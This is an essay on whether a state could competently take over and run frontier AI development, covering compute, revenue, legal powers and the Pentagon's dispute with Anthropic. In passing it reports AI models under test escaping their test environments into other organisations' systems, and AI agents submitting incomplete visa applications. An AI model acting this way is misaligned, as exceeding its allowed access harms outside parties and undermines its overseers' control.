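# Nationalising advanced AI: could a state run a frontier AI programme competently?

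## What it means for a state to take over advanced AI

Nationalisation is the transfer of private companies or assets into state ownership. Governments have nationalised railways, mines, banks and oil companies. In the United States, officials, researchers and commentators now discuss whether to do something similar with the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI build such systems. All five are American, and none is state-owned. The chip designer Nvidia supplies much of the hardware. China has its own developers, while most other states are customers.

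The political question of whether a state should take over these companies is separate from the practical question of whether it could then do their work competently. The answer to the practical question depends on what the work involves.

### Making and selling a frontier model

A frontier model is a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values, called weights. The weights start out random, so the model's first output is noise. During training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its guess at the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. After trillions of words, the model has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason. The developer then trains it further on programming and mathematics problems that a computer can mark, and on examples of how it should behave. The finished weights are a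 computer file, so anyone who copies the file has the model without paying for the training.

A large part of that cost is compute, the chips and chip-time that a developer uses to train, test and run its models. More compute, more text and a larger model together reduce the model's prediction errors predictably. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* (2024) that each further improvement is smaller and costs exponentially more. A developer also cannot tell from the error rate what new tasks the model will manage.

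Deployment means putting the model on servers and letting customers use it. People pay by subscription, and businesses pay by volume when their own software sends requests to the model. Customers don't usually receive the weights, though some developers publish theirs. Serving customers also takes compute, and Ball noted that data centres for this purpose need to be near large populations, whereas a training cluster can go almost anywhere.

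No model stays at the frontier for long. In mid-November 2026, the commentator Zvi reported new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a single issue of a weekly newsletter, *AI #195*. Each model leads to the next through the AI development loop, a repeated cycle of idea, experiment, training, testing and deployment. A government that confiscated today's weights would soon have an outdated model. To stay at the frontier, it would have to keep this loop running. That requires the research core inside the developer (researchers, code, weights, experiments and the compute they run on) and a supporting economy outside it (customers, investors, chipmakers, builders, power suppliers and foreign trade).

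### Ownership, control and AI nationalism

Owning an AI company means holding its shares or its assets. The nearest American example is the US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) reports that the government took 9.9% of the company in August 2025. The $8.9 billion investment made it Intel's largest single shareholder, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). A stake of that size brings a claim on future profits and some votes, but the other shareholders can still outvote the government.

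Control of a company is the power to decide what it builds, whom it sells to and when it stops. A government can have much of this power without owning any shares. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US office that licenses sensitive exports, set terms for selling certain AI chips to China. Sellers needed approval for each case and had to give the government part of the proceeds, which Mint put at an estimated 15 to 20%. The government owned no part of Nvidia, the main seller. When a state gains more control over AI companies through law, contracts, shares or pressure, but stops short of full ownership, this is usually called soft nationalisation.

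AI nationalism is the policy of developing and controlling AI as a national asset, in competition with other states. In an early example, France announced in January 2018 that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need government approval. This was not nationalisation, since the state did not buy any companies or direct laboratories' research. Nationalisation can also have motives that have little to do with foreign rivals. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) objected to leaving such a dangerous technology with oligarchs while people's jobs and freedom are at stake.

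The distinction matters for competence because the three make very different demands on a government. A treasury can hold shares with a small staff of lawyers and accountants, but a government that chooses a laboratory's experiments needs people who could run the laboratory themselves.

### How the question arose

In his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, the investor Ian Hogarth predicted that progress in machine learning would unsettle the world economy, warfare and the pace of scientific research, and that governments would feel forced to act. He listed nine measures, roughly from most to least common: research grants, technical standards, subsidies for venture capital, direct investment, state purchasing, blocks on foreign takeovers, blocks on foreign investors, blocks on foreign partnerships, and the nationalisation of key companies. He expected governments to make much more use of the rarer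 measures within a few years. He said he was forecasting this, not recommending it. He considered nationalism a dangerous path and hoped for an eventual turn to cooperation, with AI as a global public good.

His record is mixed. Direct investment and trade restrictions have both happened, as the Intel stake and the chip licences show. But he thought Washington would leave Google alone because it would care more about its position against China, and by late 2024 the federal government was trying to break Google up. No US administration has yet reached the bottom of his list. In a passing remark that bears directly on competence, he took it as obvious that the seven largest technology companies knew more about machine learning than any state did.

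The sums in Hogarth's essay now look small. France planned to spend €1.5 billion over four years, and Britain about £600 million. Six years later, in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote about data centres that would cost $100 billion or even $1 trillion. He also forecast that the US government would end up running a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary.

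The idea appeared in an official document in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study relations with China, put a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI first among its annual recommendations. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, partly through contractor-operated laboratories, which the government owns and pays for but a company or university runs. The Commission asked Congress to give the executive branch the authority and funding to sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked for a "DX rating" for goods in the AI supply chain.

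A DX rating is the highest priority the government can give an order under rules based on the Defense Production Act, the US law that lets the president prioritise government orders and allocate scarce goods for national defence. Ball explained in Hyperdimensional that the rating would put the government first in the queue for every Nvidia processor, the processors already running in American data centres, the developers' models, and ordinary industrial goods such as electrical transformers. The government could not confiscate any of them. The Commission therefore proposed sweeping control without ownership, which Ball thought came close to command over any economic resource the government judged necessary.

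His main complaint was that the Commission had neither justified the proposal nor designed it. He could find the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" only in this recommendation, in a report of nearly 800 pages, and he guessed that some of the commissioners were raising the idea to see how the public would react. He said the Commission had left open who would lead the project, whether the government would merge the leading companies and, if so, who would choose among their technical approaches, whether their many foreign employees could take part, and whether the military would release the result or keep it. He also doubted that the United States would win a race run by state command, and cited the analyst Dylan Patel's opinion that China could build a gigawatt data centre in six months.

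Some of this has aged badly. Ball expected the next generation of large models to disappoint and wondered whether anyone would need such huge data centres. Two years later Zvi wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, while allowing that they might not. But anyone who proposes a state programme still has to answer the organisational questions.

### Where matters stood in December 2026

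Washington has so far taken a much lighter approach than the Commission wanted. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new official term for AI. The signing followed a run of incidents in which AI models under test got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computer systems. Each company promises technical controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. It also contains no penalties or timetable, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to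 sign (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, it refers vaguely to possible later laws or regulations.

Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and has no statutory authority or budget. Stan pointed out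 that Ferguson is also running an FTC investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies he is supposed to coordinate with.

The Force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president. MeriTalk (2026) reported that the Force was established on 4 October, which would make the recommendations due about 1 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counted from the first official meeting, on 15 October, which gives 12 February. At that meeting, the Force adopted a charter and commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The White House said nobody there discussed new laws or rules.

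Officials without legal powers can still pressure a company. During tests between May and August, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Clayton said the government immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and stop it from happening again. MeriTalk reported that he used the case to explain why the Force was considering compulsory incident reports.

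The midterm elections of 3 November changed who else can put pressure on them. Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats by Wiblin's count in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. From January 2027 they will control committees, hearings and subpoenas, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* told companies to expect hearings, document requests and executive testimony first. New statutes are less certain, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, nevertheless expected a law within months that would require testing and approval of the most powerful models, partly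 because Trump might decide to sign it. Wiblin, who wants strict rules, was less hopeful, which fits the vote counts better, and saw more promise in hearings, bipartisan measures, and bills that are hard for a president to veto, such as the annual defence bill.

All of this concerns control. Officials have discussed ownership but decided nothing. Townhall reported that at the start of December White House officials were saying Trump's idea of a federal stake in Nvidia should be taken seriously, while Bessent objected that the company needed no government aid. In the elections, voters also passed more than 30 local measures to restrict data centres, by Hashim's count. A state programme would need data centres as much as a private one does.

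### Five tests of competence

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. It varies from task to task, so a state with an excellent tax office may run a poor laboratory. Five tests specify what competence means for frontier AI. On most of them, a state should be judged against what private developers actually achieve, which is itself imperfect.

A competent programme's best models keep pace with the best from other countries and from any domestic companies that the state has not nationalised. Any gap is fairly easy to measure on shared tests, and it is a bad sign if the gap widens over two or three rounds of the development loop.

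A competent state programme also protects its secrets, above all the model weights and the methods behind them. Private developers may not do this well themselves. Wiblin thought it entirely possible that the Chinese government was already stealing weights from American developers, although he offered no proof. Outsiders can't easily judge how secure a programme is, because thieves have no reason to disclose what they have copied.

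Avoiding accidents means that models do not harm people or break into other people's systems, in testing or in use. Private developers repeatedly failed at this in 2026. A state programme could hide its incidents, so reporting none would not prove that it had avoided them. It therefore matters whether independent evaluators can inspect the programme.

Spending can be high and still be defensible if officials can show what the money bought. Frontier AI is expensive whoever builds it, and buying an existing developer could alone cost a huge sum. Basu cited reports that Anthropic saw a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and that OpenAI was seeking funds at about $1.4 trillion. A government that paid such a price and then lost the researchers would struggle to justify the spending.

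The last test is whether the programme stays under lawful control. Legislators and courts must be able to find out what it is doing and stop it, and officials must not be able to use it for private or partisan ends. Private developers offer little guidance on this because, although a company can break the law, it does not command the police and the army. A government with sole possession of the strongest AI would also command those forces.

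## The research core and the economy it depends on

To pass any of these tests, a state would have to keep the AI development loop going. Some steps use enormous amounts of compute, while others depend mainly on researchers' judgement. Outsiders know a fair amount about the compute and much less about the researchers.

### From one idea to the next model

The loop starts with a researcher's idea, such as a different mix of training text or a change in the model's structure. Most ideas fail, so researchers test them on small models first. They train one model with the change and one without it, and compare the errors.

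An improvement in a small model may shrink or vanish in a larger one, so developers repeat promising experiments at several sizes. They then carry out "derisking runs" to test whether the changes work together before committing the largest cluster to them. Much of this has to happen in sequence. Berg and Ho (2025) suggested in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that such work might partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train and needed much more human effort than expected.

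The full-scale training run comes next. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that GPT-4.5's final run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days.

The next step is post-training, which trains the model further on marked problems and examples of good behaviour. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that this step took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the underlying model, a range so wide that it is little more than a guess. The balance also changes between models. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although its total was probably higher once experiments were included.

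Evaluators then test what the model can do, whether it could help someone cause serious harm, and whether it stays within its instructions. Running these tests also uses compute, which the published estimates don't count separately. The developer's own staff also use the new model, mainly to write code and run experiments. The problems that staff, and later customers, run into suggest the next ideas to try.

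### People and compute

The best recent evidence of a developer's size comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In October 2026 it published an S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That total is not divided among the steps of the loop, but it includes sales staff and lawyers, so the research core must be smaller.

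Compute is easier to divide, at least into what serves customers and what goes into making models.

| Developer and period | Compute spending | Serving customers | Research, training and internal use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $7 billion | about a quarter | about three-quarters | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $16 billion | about half | about half | Epoch AI, Epoch AI |
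| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | up to 49% | at least 51% | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | up to 34% | at least 66% | Tom's Hardware |

The OpenAI figures come from press reports, and those for 2024 include projections for the last quarter. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) derives the Anthropic figures from the S-1. The table counts free access to Claude as serving customers. The two companies moved in opposite directions, so there is no standard ratio for a state to copy.

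Most of the research money goes to work other than the final training run, which produces the finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion research and training bill in 2024. The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, synthetic data (training material that models generate), basic research, and models that OpenAI never released. They found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

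A government that budgeted only for one enormous training run would therefore have about a tenth of what it needed. It would also need people who could decide which experiments to spend the rest on.

The division of compute may change again as AI systems do more of the research. The *Compute Forecast* from the scenario project AI 2027 projected that a leading developer would come to use about 35% of its compute for research experiments, 20% for synthetic data, 20% for training runs, 20% for outside customers, and 5 to 10% for running the AI systems that do the research. In this forecast, as in the estimates for past years, experiments use more compute than training runs.

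### How customers pay for the next model

A developer's customers bring in revenue, and the prospect of more revenue attracts investment. The developer spends both on chips and power, trains a better model, and wins more customers. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, described this as a reinforcing cycle and thought it explained why AI clusters had grown so much faster than traditional scientific supercomputers, which depended on slowly rising government budgets.

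Anthropic has gone through this cycle very quickly. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. In the first half of 2025 its computing bill was still twice its revenue, so investors covered the difference. A year later the bill had nearly quadrupled but was only 55% of revenue (both ratios are from The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*). By then, customers could pay for the computing, including most of the research.

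The same few companies fill several roles in the AI economy. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* pointed out that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. A government that bought Anthropic would have to renegotiate all of these relationships with both firms from a weak position, because it would need their data centres immediately.

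Revenue also lags behind costs. Anthropic links its recent gains to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. Kahn (2026) stressed in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has fixed commitments to its suppliers while its customers can leave at any time. Muppidi and Hirsch reported in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers supplied roughly a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If a few large customers distrusted a state-owned developer and left, taxpayers would have to pay for the chips those customers no longer used.

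Customers supply information as well as money. Nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic. They try its models on old accounting software, messy spreadsheets and other work that no tester would think of, and they complain or leave when a model fails. Ministries and armed forces could give a state programme some of this information. But officials who have to use the state's model can't switch to a better one, so the programme would lose the clearest sign that a rival had overtaken it, which is customers leaving.

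A state AI programme would also depend on foreign suppliers. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) emphasises that building a national digital infrastructure requires traded components, many of which have only a few makers in the world. A state can replace private investors with public money much more easily than it can replace those makers.

### Two conclusions from the same anatomy

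Some people conclude from this arrangement that the core is small and concentrated enough for a state to take over entirely. A few thousand people at each of a few companies do the work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated that at the end of 2025 the five largest American developers used computing capacity equal to about 6 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put this at probably less than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

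A state could even improve on the private arrangement at first. Berg and Ho calculated that merging American AI compute under one organisation would give it four to five times as much as the largest single project, bringing forward the growth they already expected by about a year. A state could also stop serving the public and give the chips used for that to researchers. Ending public access would also deny rivals a useful source of training material. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* these probably included other developers training their models on Claude's answers.

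This argument works better for the people than for the computers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so a state that seized either company would get leases and very few chips. Google's AI laboratory shares its parent company's computers with advertising, search and paying cloud customers. Anthropic uses chips from four makers and manages all its capacity as a single pool for training models and serving customers. Since there are no separate research computers to seize, the state would have to take the data centres as well, or keep paying to rent them.

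Others conclude from the same structure that the core would soon fall behind if a state cut it off from the economy around it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing fleet grew from the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to about 1.74 million two years later. If a government had seized the company at the end of 2023 and bought no more compute, it would have had about 6% of what OpenAI was using by the end of 2025.

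The seized weights would lose their value too. In a review of its work from 2025, Epoch AI found that new capabilities in frontier models are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

### A cluster frozen in time

A state that seized an AI cluster as powerful as any in the world and then bought nothing more would quickly fall behind. Pilz and colleagues collected public information on about 500 AI supercomputers and found that the performance of the leading ones grew about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, with more chips and better chips contributing about equally. At that rate, the state's cluster would have 40% of the performance of the best cluster elsewhere after one year, 16% after two years and 6.4% after three.

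The result depends on what the state competes with and what it goes on buying.

| Case | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| State buys nothing; frontier grows 2.5-fold a year, like all leading clusters | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| State buys nothing; frontier grows 2.7-fold, like leading company clusters | 37% | 14% | 5% |
| State buys nothing; frontier grows fourfold, like OpenAI's whole fleet | 25% | 6% | 1.6% |
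| State's compute grows 1.9-fold, like leading public clusters; frontier grows 2.7-fold | 70% | 50% | 35% |

The state would take longer each year to train a competitive model, because its frozen cluster would stay at the same speed while its rivals expanded. One year after the seizure, the cluster would need 250 days to do the same amount of calculation that a rival could do in 100. Two years after the seizure, it would need 625 days, and by the time that run finished, rivals would have had most of another two years to expand.

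Pilz and colleagues' sample covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, so the growth rate is uncertain. Later evidence suggests that their estimate was not too high, although it comes from comparing just two clusters, which is too few to establish a trend. In March 2025 the largest cluster in their data was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips. By the end of that year Amazon's campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, 2.5 times as much after nine months.

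Colossus also shows that a cluster can still be valuable after others overtake it. By May 2026 xAI had agreed to rent Anthropic the entire original site, which had grown somewhat by then, and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year. A state with last year's machines could still use them to do valuable research, serve its own ministries, or train many smaller models.

The example is too harsh in one important respect, because a developer has chips on order as well as in use. If the state honoured the contracts and the suppliers delivered, capacity bought 12 to 18 months ahead would keep arriving after the takeover. The programme might then keep pace for a year or more without making any good purchasing decisions of its own, and ministers would be tempted to take the credit. The first sign of trouble would be a lack of new orders. A programme that had ordered nothing for the year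 after next would already be falling behind, even if its current model were the best in the world.

Growth at the frontier may also slow. Epoch AI noted in May that OpenAI and Anthropic had been growing faster than the industry, which they can do only until they use most of the world's AI compute. Beyond that point, fourfold annual growth would require total spending on chips and data centres to more than double each year, from a base already near $1 trillion. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, a cluster frozen at frontier size would still have 67% of the frontier's compute after one year and 44% after two. A state could therefore move more slowly if it took over late in the boom rather than in the middle.

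### Better algorithms

Defenders of a state takeover can reasonably reply that researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute, so a talented team with old chips could make up for its weaker hardware with better ideas.

But rivals gain from better algorithms too. Suppose that in one year researchers everywhere learn to get three times as much from each chip. The frozen cluster then does three times as much work as before. The best cluster elsewhere, which is 2.5 times as powerful, does 7.5 times as much as the frozen cluster originally did, so the state still has 40% of the frontier's computing capacity. To draw level, its researchers would have to get 7.5 times as much from each chip in the year that everyone else got three times as much, and then do the same again the following year.

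Secrecy could help if the state kept its own discoveries secret and still read what others published. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and the side with more compute can run more of them. OpenAI spent about nine-tenths of its 2024 research compute budget on experiments and other exploratory work, so a state whose cluster stopped growing would probably find new ideas more slowly too.

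Copying is the more promising way to save compute. Denain and Wu listed several ways a follower can skip compute-heavy exploration: it can read publications, hear rumours, train on a leading model's answers, study how that model behaves, or learn that something is possible. Followers should then be able to put a larger share of their research compute into final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic had accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, fitted this prediction, but Z.ai did not. MiniMax's share also dropped to about 12%, close to OpenAI's, when Denain and Wu left out its Hailuo models. They considered the evidence inconclusive.

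Copying would at best let the state follow others cheaply. That could be enough if the government wants a dependable model for public services, but to be first it has to find out for itself what works.

Better algorithms do help a state reach a fixed goal. If officials want a system that can find flaws in the software that runs the power grid, for example, every improvement brings the frozen cluster closer to producing one. For that purpose, it doesn't matter that someone else's cluster gets there sooner.

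### What governments have bought so far

Any state would choose to buy some things, so it matters how fast governments buy. In Pilz and colleagues' data, companies owned less than 40% of AI computing performance in 2019 and about 80% in early 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and the rest had mixed ownership. The real shift may have been larger, because companies are more secretive about their machines.

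The leading government and university clusters improved 1.9-fold a year throughout this period, while the leading company clusters improved 2.7-fold. In 2019 the most powerful AI supercomputer in the data was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge laboratory. By March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at the government's Lawrence Livermore laboratory, had 22% of the performance of Colossus. El Capitan cost about $600 million, against an estimated $7 billion for Colossus.

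Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 are newer, but they count chips by developer and don't give the public sector's share. As a rough comparison, El Capitan had 22% of Colossus's computing power, equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, or 2.5% of what OpenAI alone was using nine months later.

These figures reflect what governments wanted as well as what they could do. Governments built a few machines for scientific research, while companies built dozens to serve millions of users. A government that wanted to compete could rent commercial capacity, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and spend far more than it has in the past. But if it took over a leading developer and then bought compute only as fast as governments have in the past, it would have half the frontier's compute after two years and about a third after three.

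### How long the programme has to last

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to programmes of different lengths. A takeover gives the state a stock of people, chips and knowledge, but the economy around the research core is what makes that stock grow. The longer the state intends to run the programme, the more it needs that growth.

A government that stopped serving customers could raise research compute by about half at a developer that divided its chips as Anthropic did in early 2026, or double it at one that divided them as OpenAI did in 2025. With the frontier growing 2.5-fold a year, that gain equals five to nine months of growth. This is a generous estimate, since some of the chips that serve customers may be in the wrong place, or too poorly connected, for a large training run. The government would also give up the revenue that pays for the next chips.

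Merging the developers would give the state a longer lead. A four- to fivefold advantage over a single rival lasts 18 to 21 months if the rival grows 2.5-fold a year, and 12 to 14 months if it grows fourfold. It would last longer if the merger included every large American developer and the strongest remaining rival were a smaller one abroad. But the state could not use all of this advantage at once. Berg and Ho warned that a very large increase in scale needs preparatory experiments and derisking runs, which take time however many chips are available. Reorganising several companies would use up more of the lead.

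A seizure could therefore suit a government that wants to secure a dangerous model, halt a particular line of work, or make one concentrated effort lasting a year or so. It is much less suited to staying at the frontier indefinitely, because the state would then have to keep the customers, investors and suppliers, or take over their roles.

A state that built AGI first would probably still have to worry about its rivals, although people who want a race to AGI often assume otherwise and treat it as a short programme. If rivals reproduced the result within a year, as they have tended to do with earlier capabilities, the state would have to go on to the next model, and the one after that. AGI might be different if it could do the research itself and so extend its owner's lead, but it would still need chips for its experiments.

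## Legal powers for taking control

A government planning a programme of any length would first need legal authority over companies it does not own. American law provides several instruments, from conditions in ordinary purchase contracts to expropriation. The weaker ones leave a company's managers in charge and require little work from officials. The stronger ones require an act of Congress, a great deal of money, or both, and make officials responsible for the work itself. In 2026 the Trump administration used or threatened to use most of the instruments short of seizure, which provides some evidence of what they can achieve.

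### Contract terms and the two refusals

Like any large customer, the government can set conditions when it buys AI. A contract can specify what the model must do, who may use it, and which rights the government gets in the software. But the government cannot make a company sign, and it cannot control what the company builds for anyone else. Congress can cut off funding, and contractors can take disputes to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most money claims against the federal government.

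The Pentagon had prepared for such negotiations by publishing a guide in August 2025 to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI systems. Within five months, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026), it was in dispute with Anthropic, a key contractor, and its coherent strategy had become conflicted.

Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. That September the Pentagon insisted on access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic later told a court that it had agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military should make operational decisions, but argued that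 current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*).

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and threatened to use the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday, but Amodei refused. Lawfare's *The Pentagon Goes to War With Anthropic* (2026) gave the deadline as 5:01 p.m. on 27 February and noted that the Pentagon's spokesman agreed the two disputed uses would be unlawful. So the argument was largely about who should decide what the law allowed.

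The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists three measures the government took in response. The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. None of these measures relied on the Defense Production Act.

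### The supply-chain risk designation in court

A supply-chain risk designation lets a department exclude a supplier whose products might expose its systems to sabotage or subversion. It doesn't let the department order the supplier to make or change anything. Officials had traditionally applied the label to companies linked to foreign adversaries.

The Pentagon relied on two statutes that are challenged in different courts. Anthropic sued in both and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and struck it down in August, finding that the Pentagon had violated the company's right to free speech. She called the government's record "slim". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the government acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic".

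The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the other designation. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed limited financial harm to a single company against having a court manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology" during a war (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised, and that it did not matter whether Anthropic's motives were good. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft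 Henderson, replied that the statute did not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

In March the legal scholars Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) predicted in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the government would lose, and called the designation political theatre. Their prediction has been right about one statute but, so far, wrong about the other.

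The case is still open. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the majority had extended a law aimed at hostile foreign actors so that it could apply to every government contractor. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). If the ruling stands, the Pentagon will be able to threaten any developer that builds limits on use into its models.

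The surviving power is still much narrower than the one originally announced. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but this ruling does not keep Anthropic out of the rest of the government. In court, the Justice Department had also narrowed the designation that Judge Lin struck down. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records the department's assurance that contractors could go on using Claude for other customers.

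### Commanding a company and getting good work from it

A threat to stop buying is weak against a supplier with plenty of other customers. The Pentagon wanted Claude without the two restrictions, but it ended up losing the model. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's claim that the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business, but investors were not put off for long. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) gave the company's value as $380 billion on the day of the deadline. It closed its first day on the stock market in November at about $1.75 trillion, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026).

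Hegseth never tried compulsion, which might have worked better than exclusion. A court order could have made Anthropic hand over the existing model. But the Pentagon would also have needed the company's staff to retrain the model, fix its faults and supply the next version, and officials would have found it hard to tell whether the staff were doing this well. An inspector can weigh a steel beam and test its strength, but a model can pass every agreed test and still be worse than the one its makers could have built, without anyone outside the laboratory knowing what they left out.

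The judges in the majority thought Anthropic might shape a model so that it fails at tasks the company dislikes. If a developer can do this, a department has more reason to worry when it forces an unwilling developer to work for it.

However, one dispute over two restrictions is weak evidence about a full takeover. Anthropic had already accepted almost everything the Pentagon asked for, and many researchers might work willingly for a government whose aims they shared. Still, the case suggests that officials should agree on a programme's purpose with the people who will do the work before taking control.

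### Export and secrecy rules

Export controls let the US government decide which foreigners may receive a technology. They can also apply inside a laboratory, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export. Officials can use these rules to delay a release, close off markets and restrict who works on a project, but not to make a company train a better model. Companies have little recourse in court, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export control law from the usual judicial review of agencies. They can still bring constitutional claims.

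The government used this power on Anthropic too. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Floats Giving 5% Stake To Government* reports that the government put export controls on the company's Fable 5 model, out of concern that malicious actors could misuse it, and later removed them. Anthropic announced the removal at the end of June, after negotiations with officials (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). The White House also asked OpenAI in June to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners, a source told CNN.

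A request like this is quick and gives a company little to challenge in court, but it works only while the company would rather comply than risk what the government might do next.

US secrecy law gives the government limited control over private AI research. Officials can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls, which covers research done under a secret contract but not a private company's own discoveries. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government suppress patent applications, but AI developers can avoid it by keeping their methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents. Information about the design of nuclear weapons is an exception, because under the Atomic Energy Act it can be secret from the moment anyone creates it. Congress would have to pass a similar law for AI, and companies or researchers would probably challenge it on free-speech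 grounds.

### The Defense Production Act

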